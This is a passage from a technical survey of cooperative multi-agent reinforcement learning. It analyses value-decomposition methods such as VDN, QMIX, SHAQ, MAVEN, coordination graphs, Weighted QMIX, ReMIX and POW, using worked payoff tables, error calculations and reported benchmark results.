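The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a team's total so that the shares add up. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, credits each with the increase in value when it joins, and averages over all possible orders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, adapted it to tasks with many steps. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a coalition, meaning a group of agents that have already joined, and let $Q_{\mathcal{C}}$ be its action-value. The increase from adding agent $i$ with action $a_i$ is

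$$\Phi_i(s, a_i \mid \mathcal{C}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}}} Q_{\mathcal{C} \cup \{i\}}(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}}, a_i) - \max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}}} Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}})$$

and the agent's credit is

$$Q_i^{\phi}(s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{N} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{C}|!\,(n - |\mathcal{C}| - 1)!}{n!}\; \Phi_i(s, a_i \mid \mathcal{C})$$

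where $\mathcal{N}$ is the whole team. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $\mathcal{C}$ come before agent $i$.

To apply this to the risky game, one must decide what an absent agent does. If it counts as playing $x$, the first agent to join can raise the payoff from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 8. Each agent is first in half the orders, so its credit for $y$ is $(1 + 7)/2 = 4$. When both agents play $y$, the rules compare as follows:

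| Rule | Credit per agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| VDN utility, random data | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| Difference reward, default $x$ | 7 | 14 |
| Aristocrat utility, random policy | 3.5 | 7 |
| Shapley value, absent agents play $x$ | 4 | 8 |

With this default, an agent's difference reward is the credit it would get if it always joined last. Wang, Gu and colleagues similarly point out that COMA's credits generally do not add up to the team's value, because each credit is calculated for only one position in the order.

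The theory assumes that every coalition has a value, that rewards are never negative, and that two separate coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart. The risky game meets the last condition, since 8 is more than 1 + 1. The buzzer game fails it, because either agent can earn 1 alone and together they still earn only 1.

To obtain a learning rule, Wang, Gu and colleagues also require each agent's optimal Shapley value to equal a positive weight $w_i$ times the team's value, minus an offset $b_i \geq 0$. The sum of $b_i / w_i$ over the agents must be zero. They rely on non-zero offsets to allow for agents that contribute nothing, but no term in this sum can be negative, so every offset must be zero. At the optimal joint action, the method therefore gives every agent $1/n$ of the team's value. A robot with a flat battery has a Shapley value of zero, but it would get the same share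 as the robot that makes the deliveries.

The resulting algorithm, Shapley Q-learning or SHAQ, is close to VDN. Its temporal-difference error is

$$r + \gamma \sum_{i} \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i) - \sum_{i} \lambda_i(s, a_i)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ took its highest-utility action, and otherwise a network computes it. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives VDN. To compute the other coefficients, SHAQ samples groups of teammates, averages the utilities within each group, and feeds each average, together with agent $i$'s utility, into a small monotonic network. It doesn't measure what a group would earn alone, because the environment doesn't provide that reward. Although the theory defines the split explicitly, in practice SHAQ still learns it from the team reward.

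Wang, Gu and colleagues tested SHAQ on a grid world in which eight predators hunt eight prey. A capture by two predators earns a reward of 10, and a lone attempt is penalized. SHAQ solved the task at every penalty they tried, while QMIX and QPLEX did clearly worse at a penalty of 2. VDN also did well when exploration decreased slowly, over a million steps. The penalties make some rewards negative, so the theory behind SHAQ does not strictly cover this task. On six of the harder SMAC maps, with five runs per method, SHAQ outperformed all the baselines except on 6h_vs_8z, where a version of Weighted QMIX beat it.

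The paper also reports the credits given to individual agents. In one snapshot of the hunt, two predators capturing a prey had values of 4.29 and 4.06. In another, two predators next to a prey but not capturing it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. The order is sensible, but these values estimate future returns, so a predator's position may explain much of the difference. In a simple SMAC battle with three units, SHAQ's values were almost equal across agents when all acted greedily, as its theory predicts. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX also gave almost equal values in that battle, but not in more complicated ones.

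### What the split leaves open

Utilities are not comparable between agents because VDN's solution has free constants. In the risky game, adding 100 to both of A's utilities and subtracting 100 from both of B's changes neither $Q_{tot}$ nor any agent's choice. A's utility for $y$ is then 103.25 and B's is −96.75, although their roles are identical.

Private observations limit how freely credit can shift between agents. A term can move from one agent's utility to another's only if both agents' histories contain the information the term depends on. This is probably why VDN's utilities in the Fetch game matched each player's own deliveries so well.

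QMIX constrains the individual utilities less, because its mixing network can also compensate for changes in their scale. In the hand-built network, doubling all the utilities and halving the first layer's weights leaves $Q_{tot}$ unchanged for every joint action. But the derivative when both agents play $y$ falls from 11 to 5.5, so the size of an agent's weight does not measure its importance either. *NA²Q* (2023) defines credit assignment as inferring what the individual value functions contribute to $Q_{tot}$. These contributions describe the factored estimate and can differ from what the agents contributed to the reward.

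Even with the constants at zero, a utility does not measure contribution. Suppose A's two actions earn the team 0 and 10 and B's actions have no effect. With random data, A's utilities are −2.5 and 7.5, and B's are 2.5 for both actions. B's utility is higher than A's whenever A makes the wrong choice, even though B contributes nothing. Utilities are only meaningful for comparing an agent's own actions. A's differ by the full 10, while B's are equal, so B has no reason to prefer either action.

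That comparison is reliable only if the data vary enough. If the two agents in the risky game had always acted alike, the data would contain only the payoffs 0 and 8, and the fit would determine only the sum of the agents' advantages for $y$, which is 8. Advantages of 4 and 4 would fit perfectly, but so would 12 and −4, which would make one agent choose $x$. VDN applies identical corrections to both agents, so tabular utilities that start out equal would reach 4 and 4. If they started out unequal, the initial difference between the agents' advantages would remain, because nothing in the data could correct it.

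## Coordination problems that sums and monotonic mixing cannot represent

In the risky game from the VDN section, $y$ is the better action whatever the teammate does. This changes if two $x$s pay 2 instead of 0. In the journal paper on QMIX, Rashid and colleagues give the resulting table as an example that monotonic mixing cannot represent:

| | Agent 2 plays $x$ | Agent 2 plays $y$ |
|---|---|---|
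| **Agent 1 plays $x$** | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays $y$** | 1 | 8 |

If agent 2 plays $x$, the team's reward is 1 higher when agent 1 plays $x$ than when it plays $y$. If agent 2 plays $y$, the reward is 7 higher when agent 1 also plays $y$. The ranking of agent 1's actions therefore depends on what agent 2 does, so a monotonic $Q_{tot}$ must get some payoffs wrong.

### A wrong table can give the right choice

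Suppose the data cover all four cells equally and both agents have a higher utility for $y$. Then $Q_{tot}$ cannot be higher for two $x$s than for one $x$ and one $y$, even though the payoffs are 2 and 1 respectively. The best fit keeps the 8 and gives each of the three lower cells their average, 4/3, for a total squared error of 2/3. By direct calculation, every other ranking of the actions gives a total squared error of at least 24.5.

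Three of the four values are wrong, but both agents play $y$ and the team earns 8. The maximum of $Q_{tot}$ is also 8, so the targets for earlier steps are correct. The best-fitting sum has values 0, 3, 3 and 6, so it leads to the same choice but underestimates the maximum.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, call this kind of fit a projection. It replaces the target values $Q$ with the closest values $q$ that a monotonic function can produce:

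$$\Pi Q = \arg\min_{q\ \text{monotonic}}\ \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - q(s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

Whenever the projection onto QMIX's monotonic functions makes the best joint action greedy, it provably also gets that action's value exactly right. The greedy joint action only needs a value at least as high as all the others, and the best joint action already has the highest target, so the projection can leave its value unchanged.

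More than one monotonic function can be closest to the true values. Suppose two agents with two actions each earn 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. One best fit assigns 1 to the first matching pair and 1/3 to each of the other three joint actions. Another does the same with the second matching pair. Either fit leads the team to an optimal joint action. But because there are two solutions, QMIX's update is not a contraction, so it lacks the property that guarantees tabular Q-learning updates converge to a single answer.

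### A game that both methods get wrong

Son and colleagues use a larger game, in which the agents earn 8 if both play A, lose 12 if only one does, and otherwise earn nothing:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The table satisfies IGM, since any utilities that rank A first lead to the best joint action. But it is not monotonic, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C.

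When the data cover all nine cells equally, the best-fitting sum gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The averages are −5.33 for A, −4 for B and C, and −4.44 overall. The best joint action, two As, therefore gets $-5.33 - 5.33 + 4.44 = -6.22$, the lowest fitted value, while two Bs get −3.56.

Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps with entirely random actions:

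| Actions | Payoff | Best-fitting sum | Learned by VDN | Learned by QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| A, B | −12 | −4.89 | −4.57 | −8.08 |
| A, C | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 | −8.08 |
| B, A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.35 | −8.08 |
| C, A | −12 | −4.89 | −3.87 | −8.08 |
| B, B | 0 | −3.56 | −3.51 | 0.01 |
| B, C | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 | 0.03 |
| C, B | 0 | −3.56 | −3.02 | 0.01 |
| C, C | 0 | −3.56 | −3.14 | 0.02 |

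VDN's greedy joint action is (C, B) and QMIX's is (B, C), so both teams earn 0 instead of 8. QMIX estimates the payoffs almost perfectly when neither agent chooses A, but it gives (A, A) the same estimate as the joint actions with a payoff of −12.

### Did QMIX find the best monotonic fit?

Son and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure to the monotonicity constraint. One can check this by calculating the best monotonic fits directly, again with equal data on all cells. The figures below come from such calculations, not from any of the papers.

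If both agents rank A last, $Q_{tot}$ for (A, A) cannot exceed its value for the cells with one A. The best fit gives these five cells their average payoff, $(8 - 48)/5 = -8$, and gives the other four their true payoffs. QMIX learned almost exactly these values. The squared error is 256 for (A, A) and 16 for each of the four cells with one A, or 320 in total.

If both agents rank A first, the cells with one A must have values at least as high as those with none. The best fit then assigns −6 to all eight of these cells and keeps (A, A) at 8. Each of the eight is off by 6, so the total squared error is 288. No other ranking gives a lower error, so the best monotonic fit makes (A, A) greedy, but QMIX did not find this fit.

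The mixing network could have represented this fit. Son and colleagues used ReLU units in their version of QMIX, and one such unit is enough. With a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C,

$$Q_{tot} = -6 + 14\,\max(0,\ Q_1 + Q_2 - 1)$$

gives 8 for (A, A) and −6 for everything else. The failure in this game therefore came from training. A likely cause is that A has the lowest average payoff, so its utilities fall early on, and from there small corrections lead to the fit that ranks A last.

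A slightly smaller prize makes the constraint itself responsible. With a payoff of 6 for (A, A), the fit that ranks A first still has an error of 288, but the error of the other falls to 259.2:

| Prize for (A, A) | Error if A ranks last | Error if A ranks first | Choice of the best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 320 | 288 | (A, A) |
| 6 | 259.2 | 288 | B or C for both agents |

The best monotonic fit favours A when the prize is above about 6.97, while the best-fitting sum favours A only when it is above 12. Between these two values, an exact monotonic fit gives the right choice and a sum does not.

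*Weighted QMIX* uses the game with the prize of 8 to show that the projection can select the wrong joint action. The paper's fit gives (A, A) a value of −12 and all the other cells their true payoffs. Its squared error is $20^2 = 400$, so it is not the closest monotonic function. Rashid and colleagues argue that a higher value for (A, A) would add more error in the other cells than it removed. But raising all five pooled cells from −12 to −8 adds 64 to the error of the four cells with a payoff of −12 and takes 144 off the error of (A, A). The projection can still select the wrong joint action, as the prize of 6 shows, but this table is not an example of it.

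Son and colleagues also trained the methods on 310 random tables of the same size, with payoffs between 0 and 1. VDN and QMIX did equally well in 291 tables, and both missed the best joint action in 177 of those. QMIX did better than VDN in 14 tables and worse in 5. Its more flexible mixing function therefore rarely led to a better choice, though the results do not show how often the best monotonic fit would have chosen better than VDN.

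### Relative overgeneralization

VDN's choice in the three-action game follows from the average payoffs. Against a teammate that acts at random, A earns an average of −5.33 and each of the other actions earns −4. Each agent therefore avoids A, even though A is its part of the best joint action. This is called relative overgeneralization, a term that *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) credits to earlier work by Panait and colleagues. It also explains why the independent learners in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game settled for a payoff of 2.

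The problem reinforces itself because each agent's average payoff from A depends on how often the other plays A. If agent 2 plays A with probability $p$, agent 1's expected payoff is $8p - 12(1-p) = 20p - 12$ from A and $-12p$ from B or C, so A is better on average only if $p$ is above 0.375. Under uniformly random play, $p$ is 1/3, just below that threshold. Once both agents avoid A, they play it only when they explore. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $p$ falls to 1.7% and A's average payoff to about −11.7, so A looks even worse in the new data. But if both agents had happened to play A 40% of the time early on, A would have had the higher average payoff, and the same process would have led them to the best joint action.

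Böhmer and colleagues point out that utilities can represent every deterministic joint policy, including the best one. In this game, giving A the highest utility is enough. But learning such utilities from the data is difficult, because when the value function cannot represent the difference between coordinated and uncoordinated actions, the penalties in the many bad cells hide the reward in the good one.

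### Hunting in pairs

Predator-prey tasks extend this problem over many steps. Several predators on a grid have to catch a moving prey together, and the team loses reward when a predator tries alone. In Son and colleagues' version, a predator catches a prey by standing next to it. The team receives a reward of 1 if at least two predators do so at once and loses $P$ if only one does.

A one-step simplification shows what the penalty does. Suppose two predators are close to the prey, and each decides whether to attack or wait. The team earns 1 if both attack, $-P$ if one does, and 0 if neither does. With $P = 1.5$, these are the payoffs of the three-action game divided by 8. Attacking is better on average only if the teammate attacks with a probability above

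$$\frac{P}{1 + 2P}$$

which is 25% for $P = 0.5$, 33% for $P = 1$ and 37.5% for $P = 1.5$. The higher the penalty, the more reliable a teammate has to be before an agent learns to join in.

Son and colleagues tested these three penalties with two predators and one prey on a 5×5 grid, and with four predators and two prey on a 7×7 grid. At the lowest penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to hunt well in both settings, though more slowly than QTRAN. At the higher penalties, their two predators coordinated only to a limited extent and mostly tried to avoid being alone next to the prey. Their four predators did not cooperate at all and learned to run away from the prey.

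Böhmer and colleagues made the task harder, with eight predators and eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Catching is a separate action, and two predators next to the same prey must both choose it. The team then earns 10, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. Without a penalty for lone attempts, VDN did as well as their own method. With a penalty of 1, VDN's results became unreliable, and from 1.5 upwards it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0, which is what a team gets if it never tries to catch anything.

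*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a typical result of such training on a similar task: all the predators crowd into a corner of the grid and stop exploring. It also reports that even a centralised network that received all agents' observations could not learn to capture prey properly when lone attempts carried a penalty.

Whether a sum fails also depends on how the agents explore. In the SHAQ experiments described earlier, VDN did well on a task of this kind when exploration decreased slowly. VDN failed under Böhmer and colleagues' training settings, but their results don't rule out that it could succeed with a different training schedule.

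### Exploring as a team: MAVEN

A single Q-learner can usually avoid getting stuck by exploring more. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, argue that this remedy can backfire with monotonic mixing. They start from a game in which C is a safe action that guarantees the team 10. The table gives each payoff, followed in brackets by the value QMIX learned when the data covered all cells equally:

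| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10.4 (6.08) | 0 (6.08) | 10 (8.95) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 (6.00) | 10 (5.99) | 10 (8.87) |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 10 (8.99) | 10 (8.99) | 10 (11.87) |

QMIX chooses (C, C), which earns the team only 0.4 less than the best joint action. But it estimates the maximum as 11.87, more than any joint action earns. The learned values are almost exactly a sum, since agent 1's switch from A to C adds about 2.9 whether agent 2 plays A or C. In the actual payoffs, one agent playing C is enough to secure the 10, so a second C adds nothing. QMIX's standard mixing network cannot represent this structure, which probably explains the overestimate. The buzzer game has the same structure.

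Mahajan and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger. They consider tables of this shape in which the best joint action gives a reward of $R + \delta$ and most others give $R$. With two agents, three actions and equal data on all cells, QMIX misses the best joint action for any $\delta$ up to $R/2$. If $R = 10$, a team could settle for 10 when 15 was available, however long it trained.

A second theorem covers epsilon-greedy exploration that decreases over time. For a suitable range of $\delta$, it gives a lower bound on the probability that QMIX learns the wrong action:

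$$1 - \left(e^{-T\epsilon^2/2} + (k^n - 1)\,e^{-T\epsilon^2 / (2(k^n-1)^2)}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ the exploration rate at the end, $n$ the number of agents and $k$ the number of actions per agent. After 100,000 steps with two agents and three actions, the bound is 99.7% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ it is below zero and so gives no information.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that more exploration lowers QMIX's chance of learning the best action. Intuitively, extra random actions produce more data from the bad cells, and the constrained network then cannot keep the correct value for the good one. However, the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, so it shows that failure is nearly certain at high exploration rates but not that lower rates lead to success.

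Their remedy, multi-agent variational exploration (MAVEN), lets the whole team commit to one way of playing for an entire episode. At the start of each episode, a separate policy uses the initial state to draw a value $z$, which all agents receive. Their utilities depend on $z$ as well as on their own histories. For each $z$, the agents learn a different monotonic $Q_{tot}$ in the same way as QMIX. In the three-action game with the prize of 8, for example, both agents could favour A under one value of $z$ and B under another. Under the first value, most of the data would come from (A, A), so the fit could be accurate for that cell.

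This design doesn't force different values of $z$ to produce different behaviour, so MAVEN adds a training term that rewards the team when a second network can predict $z$ from the agents' behaviour during the episode. The policy that chooses $z$ learns from the episode's total reward, so it comes to choose the values of $z$ that lead to the highest reward.

Mahajan and colleagues tested MAVEN on a ten-step game whose first step has non-monotonic payoffs. One first move leads to a total of 10, and the other can lead to 13 if the agents follow it through and change their actions at the last step. Over 20 runs, the median return was 10 for QMIX and 13 for MAVEN. In another test, two marines in StarCraft could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the short one closed halfway through training. MAVEN switched to the long corridor, but QMIX did not recover.

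MAVEN still uses monotonic mixing for each value of $z$, but it relaxes the conditions for separate execution. The policy that draws $z$ needs the initial state, and the agents must receive the same $z$ before they start. After that, they act without communicating.

### Values for pairs of agents

Deep coordination graphs, the method that Böhmer and colleagues propose, make the value function itself more expressive. A coordination graph connects pairs of agents by edges, and each edge $\{i, j\}$ has a payoff function $f_{ij}$ that scores the two agents' actions together. If the graph has $m$ edges, the joint action-value is the average utility plus the average payoff per edge:

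$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{edges } ij} f_{ij}(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j)$$

Without edges, this is VDN apart from the scaling. With an edge between two agents, the payoff function can reproduce any two-agent table, including the one with the 8 and the −12s. Eight agents with an edge between every pair have 28 edges. If each agent has six actions, each edge has 36 payoffs, which makes 1,008 payoffs, compared with about 1.7 million joint actions.

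Each agent can no longer choose by looking only at its own utilities. To find a good joint action, the agents exchange messages along the edges. For each action $a_j$ that agent $j$ might take, agent $i$ sends the highest value it could contribute in response:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \tfrac{1}{m} f_{ij}(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big]$$

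The last sum adds the messages from agent $i$'s other neighbours. After several rounds, each agent takes the action that maximises the sum of its own scaled utility and the messages it has received.

In the three-action game, suppose both agents' utilities are zero and the payoff function equals the table. Agent 1's message to agent 2 is 8 for A, because agent 1 could also choose A, and 0 for B and C. Agent 2 therefore chooses A, and agent 1 does too by the same reasoning, so one exchange of messages is enough. On larger graphs, the messages are guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no cycles. If it has cycles, subtracting each message's average before sending it often helps.

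The agents need this exchange at every step, including after training, so the method suits teams with a central controller or reliable communication links. The communication also gives them information that VDN and QMIX agents lack. Böhmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the hunt in which a single predator can catch a prey, but a coin toss at each step decides whether the reward for a catch is +1 or −1. Only agents near one corner of the grid can see the result of the toss. With coordination graphs, one agent could watch the corner while the others hunted. Agents that acted separately could at best herd the prey into that corner, and they received much less reward.

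On the original hunt with a penalty of 2, every run with an edge between every pair of agents learned a near-optimal policy. When the edges formed only a line, a ring or a star, some runs succeeded and others ended with a return of 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened between agents without a shared edge, and that the agents then stopped trying to catch prey, which left no useful data for training the existing payoff functions.

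Sharing one network between all the payoff functions also mattered, because versions with a separate network for each pair learned very slowly. Each network had to learn the useful combinations of actions from its own pair's experience. Pairwise payoffs still cannot represent every task exactly. If a door opens only when three agents all push, no sum of pairwise terms equals the reward for all eight combinations of pushing and not pushing. Payoff functions for larger groups would solve this, but they need more data.

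On six StarCraft maps from SMAC, the coordination graphs did about as well as VDN in almost every case. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that SMAC probably does not suffer from relative overgeneralization. MAVEN did much better than QMIX on two of the hardest SMAC maps, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. If Böhmer and colleagues are right, that gain probably came from better exploration, and a high win rate on SMAC is weak evidence that a method can learn to hunt in pairs when lone attempts are penalized.

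## Weighting the errors: Weighted QMIX and its successors

Coordination graphs handle the hunt by having agents exchange messages at every step. *Weighted QMIX* keeps separate execution and QMIX's monotonic form, but changes how much each error counts in training. Some payoff tables can't be fitted exactly by a monotonic function, but for every table there is a monotonic function that ranks the best joint action first. Whether training finds such a function depends on which errors it penalizes most.

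### QMIX as an update and a projection

Rashid and colleagues analyse an idealised QMIX in which all agents see the full state and every round of training covers every joint action in every state. In each round, the Bellman update $\mathcal{T}$ first computes the usual Q-learning target for each joint action, averaged over the possible rewards and next states. The projection $\Pi$ from the previous section then replaces these targets with the closest monotonic function, so the whole round is $Q_{tot} \leftarrow \Pi\, \mathcal{T} Q_{tot}$.

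QMIX's projection can have several solutions and can rank the wrong joint action first. More exploration, more computation or a larger mixing network can't remove these two problems, because they occur even in the idealised version, which tries every joint action and minimises the error exactly over all monotonic functions.

A wrong ranking can also make the targets too low. The projected value of the greedy joint action never falls below that action's own target, but it can fall below the target of the best joint action. In the three-action game with a prize of 6, for example, the next Bellman update would use 0 instead of 6.

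The idealised projection gives every joint action the same weight. In practice, QMIX effectively weights each joint action by how often it appears in the replay buffer, so which joint actions it estimates most accurately depends on how the agents explored.

### Central and optimistic weighting

Weighted QMIX puts an explicit weight $w$ into the projection:

$$\Pi_w Q = \arg\min_{q\ \text{monotonic}}\ \sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s, \mathbf{a})\,\big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - q(s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

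Central weighting sets $w = 1$ for the best joint action and $w = \alpha$ for all others, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Optimistic weighting sets $w = 1$ wherever the fit is too low, $q(s, \mathbf{a}) < Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, and $w = \alpha$ elsewhere, so it doesn't require identifying the best joint action. If the fit wrongly ranks the best joint action below another, it has usually underestimated the best action's value, and that error gets full weight. Hysteretic Q-learning applies the same idea to independent learners.

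The weights make $Q_{tot}$ less accurate for most joint actions, so it becomes a poor source of targets. Rashid and colleagues therefore train an unrestricted joint value $Q_{jt}$ beside it. Both learn from the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{jt}(s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}'), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{a}}' = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}')$$

The algorithm selects the next joint action by maximising $Q_{tot}$, which takes little compute because $Q_{tot}$ is monotonic, and uses $Q_{jt}$ to estimate that action's value. If the selected action always has the highest $Q_{jt}$, this is ordinary Q-learning on joint actions, and in the idealised setting $Q_{jt}$ converges to the correct values.

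### The three-action game with weights

The effect is easy to calculate for the game with a prize of 6. The figures here are direct calculations and don't come from the paper. Each entry is the lowest weighted squared error for a given ranking of A:

| Where the agents rank A | Equal weights | Central, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Optimistic, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both first | 288 | **144** | 192 |
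| One first, the other last | 277.7 | 171 | **174** |
| Both last | **259.2** | 216 | 216 |

Rankings with A in the middle never have the lowest error. Central weighting halves the weight of the eight errors in the fit that ranks A first, which lowers its total error from 288 to 144. Every fit with a wrong greedy joint action now has a total error of at least 171, so both agents play A.

Optimistic weighting with the same $\alpha$ picks the wrong joint action in this game. The fit that ranks A first underestimates the four cells worth 0, and optimistic weighting counts those errors in full. The fit with the lowest weighted error has one agent playing A alone, for a payoff of −12. Central weighting works here for any $\alpha$ below 0.875, but optimistic weighting needs an $\alpha$ below 1/7.

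### How small the weight must be

Rashid and colleagues state a theorem for both weightings: if $\alpha$ is small enough, the projection ranks the best joint action first. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best value and the next-best one. According to the proof, a fit that misses the best joint action underestimates it by at least $\Delta$, at full weight, so its error is at least $\Delta^2$. A fit that ranks it first can get its value exactly right and makes errors only elsewhere, at a cost proportional to $\alpha$. This gives a sufficient condition,

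$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta^2 (1-\gamma)^2}{R^2\, |\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest reward and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of joint actions.

For the three-action game, which has a single step, the bound is $36 / (324 \times 9)$, or about 0.012, which is much stricter than necessary. For ten agents with nine actions each, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap as large as $R$, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so the theorem gives no practical guidance on choosing $\alpha$. The bound also shrinks with the gap, so no fixed $\alpha$ is safe for every task.

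The theorem also has an exception, which a two-by-two table is enough to show:

| | B plays $b_0$ | B plays $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays $a_0$** | 4 | 3 |
| **A plays $a_1$** | 0 | 2 |

Under central weighting, a fit that ranks $b_0$ first can match the 4 and the 3 exactly, but it must give both lower cells a value of 1, for a loss of $2\alpha$. A fit that ranks $b_1$ first matches the lower row exactly and gives both upper cells the same value between 3 and 4. Its loss is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is less than $2\alpha$ for every $\alpha > 0$. B therefore plays $b_1$ and the team earns 3. Optimistic weighting gives the same result. The proof does not account for such ties, because it raises one of the tied values and assumes that the function stays monotonic. Tao and colleagues also report a game in which the best joint action cannot stay greedy under central weighting for any $\alpha$.

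### From the theory to a trainable method

Central weighting requires finding the best joint action, which would mean searching all of them. CW-QMIX, the practical version, gives full weight to a sample if its joint action is the current greedy one, or if its target $y$ is higher than $Q_{jt}$'s estimate for the greedy one. OW-QMIX, the optimistic version, only checks whether $Q_{tot}$ is below $y$. Both tests rely on a target from a single experience, so when rewards are random, a lucky outcome can give a poor action full weight.

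$Q_{jt}$ has its own agent networks, whose outputs go into a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. This network also receives the state, and its weights can be positive or negative. The weights on the errors multiply the frequencies in the replay buffer, so exploration still affects the fit.

### Hunting and StarCraft experiments

Rashid and colleagues first tested both versions on the hunt with eight predators and a penalty of 2 for lone attempts. Both learned the task faster than QTRAN did. QMIX and QPLEX failed, as did two actor-critic methods, which train explicit policies with the help of a learned value. Adding only $Q_{jt}$ or only the weights to QMIX did not solve the task. The method needs the weights to get the ranking right and $Q_{jt}$ to supply accurate targets.

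On SMAC, the main test was longer exploration, with the rate of random actions declining over one million steps instead of the usual 50,000. Under this schedule, both weighted versions clearly outperformed all other methods on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. On bane_vs_bane, they won with either schedule, while QMIX's results depended on the amount of exploration. On 6h_vs_8z, only the weighted versions with long exploration learned a good policy.

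The results were worse on two other hard maps. Longer exploration did not help any method on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX already came close to solving the task. On corridor, only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved considerably there after Rashid and colleagues changed the first layer of the $Q_{jt}$ network, so that network was at least partly responsible for the failure.

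The best $\alpha$ also differed between tasks. Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 for the hunt, but 0.5 or 0.75 for SMAC, where setting it too low made performance much worse. The theory supports a small $\alpha$ because it assumes exact fits to complete data. With a neural network and limited experience, a small $\alpha$ probably also discards much of the information in the samples it down-weights.

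### Weights derived from regret: ReMIX

Weighted QMIX allows only two weights, 1 and $\alpha$, and its designers chose the rules for assigning them by intuition. Mei, Zhou and Lan (2023), in *ReMIX*, derive graded weights from the team's regret, the difference between the expected return of an optimal policy and that of the current one. They replace the regret with an upper bound that is easier to minimize and solve for the weights. When $Q_{tot}$ is above its target, the weight is zero. Otherwise it is proportional to

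$$(y - Q_{tot})\; e^{\,Q_{jt} - Q_{tot}}\; \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1 - \pi_i}{\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of agent $i$'s action under a policy that favours actions with higher utilities.

The first two factors refine optimistic weighting by making large underestimates count much more than small ones. If $y$ and $Q_{jt}$ are both 1 above $Q_{tot}$, the product of the two factors is about 2.7, and if both are 2 above, it is about 14.8. The third factor raises the weight when changes in the utilities barely change the mixing network's output. The derivation also has a fourth factor, which gives more weight to experience that the current policy is likely to produce, but Mei and colleagues leave it out of the algorithm because it is hard to compute.

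The algorithm then rescales the weights to a fixed range, such as 0.1 to 1, so overestimates still have some influence. The formula can't be right in every case, because the optimization problem requires non-negative weights. With two agents, derivatives of 1 and action probabilities of 0.9, the last factor is −0.8.

Mei and colleagues tested ReMIX on the hunt at four penalty levels, and it learned fastest at all of them. Weighted QMIX eventually did well too, which supports the original result. On six SMAC maps, ReMIX had the highest win rates on 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, but plain QMIX again learned fastest on corridor. Removing the factor $y - Q_{tot}$ cut the final win rate on MMM2 to below 10%, while removing the mixing-network factor left it at around 60%. In the hunt with a penalty of 1.5, raising the minimum weight from 0.1 to 0.5 left the agents with a suboptimal policy.

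### Recognizing promising joint actions: POW

In *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) aim to close the gap between ideal central weighting and CW-QMIX. Their method, POW (potentially optimal joint actions weighting), trains a third value function $Q_r$ to identify the joint actions that should receive weight.

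$Q_r$ can take a separate value for each joint action, but none of these values can exceed that of the greedy joint action. If another joint action is actually better, $Q_r$ can at most be equal for the two. POW therefore gives a weight of 1 to every joint action whose $Q_r$ is within a small tolerance of the greedy one's, and a weight of 0 to the rest.

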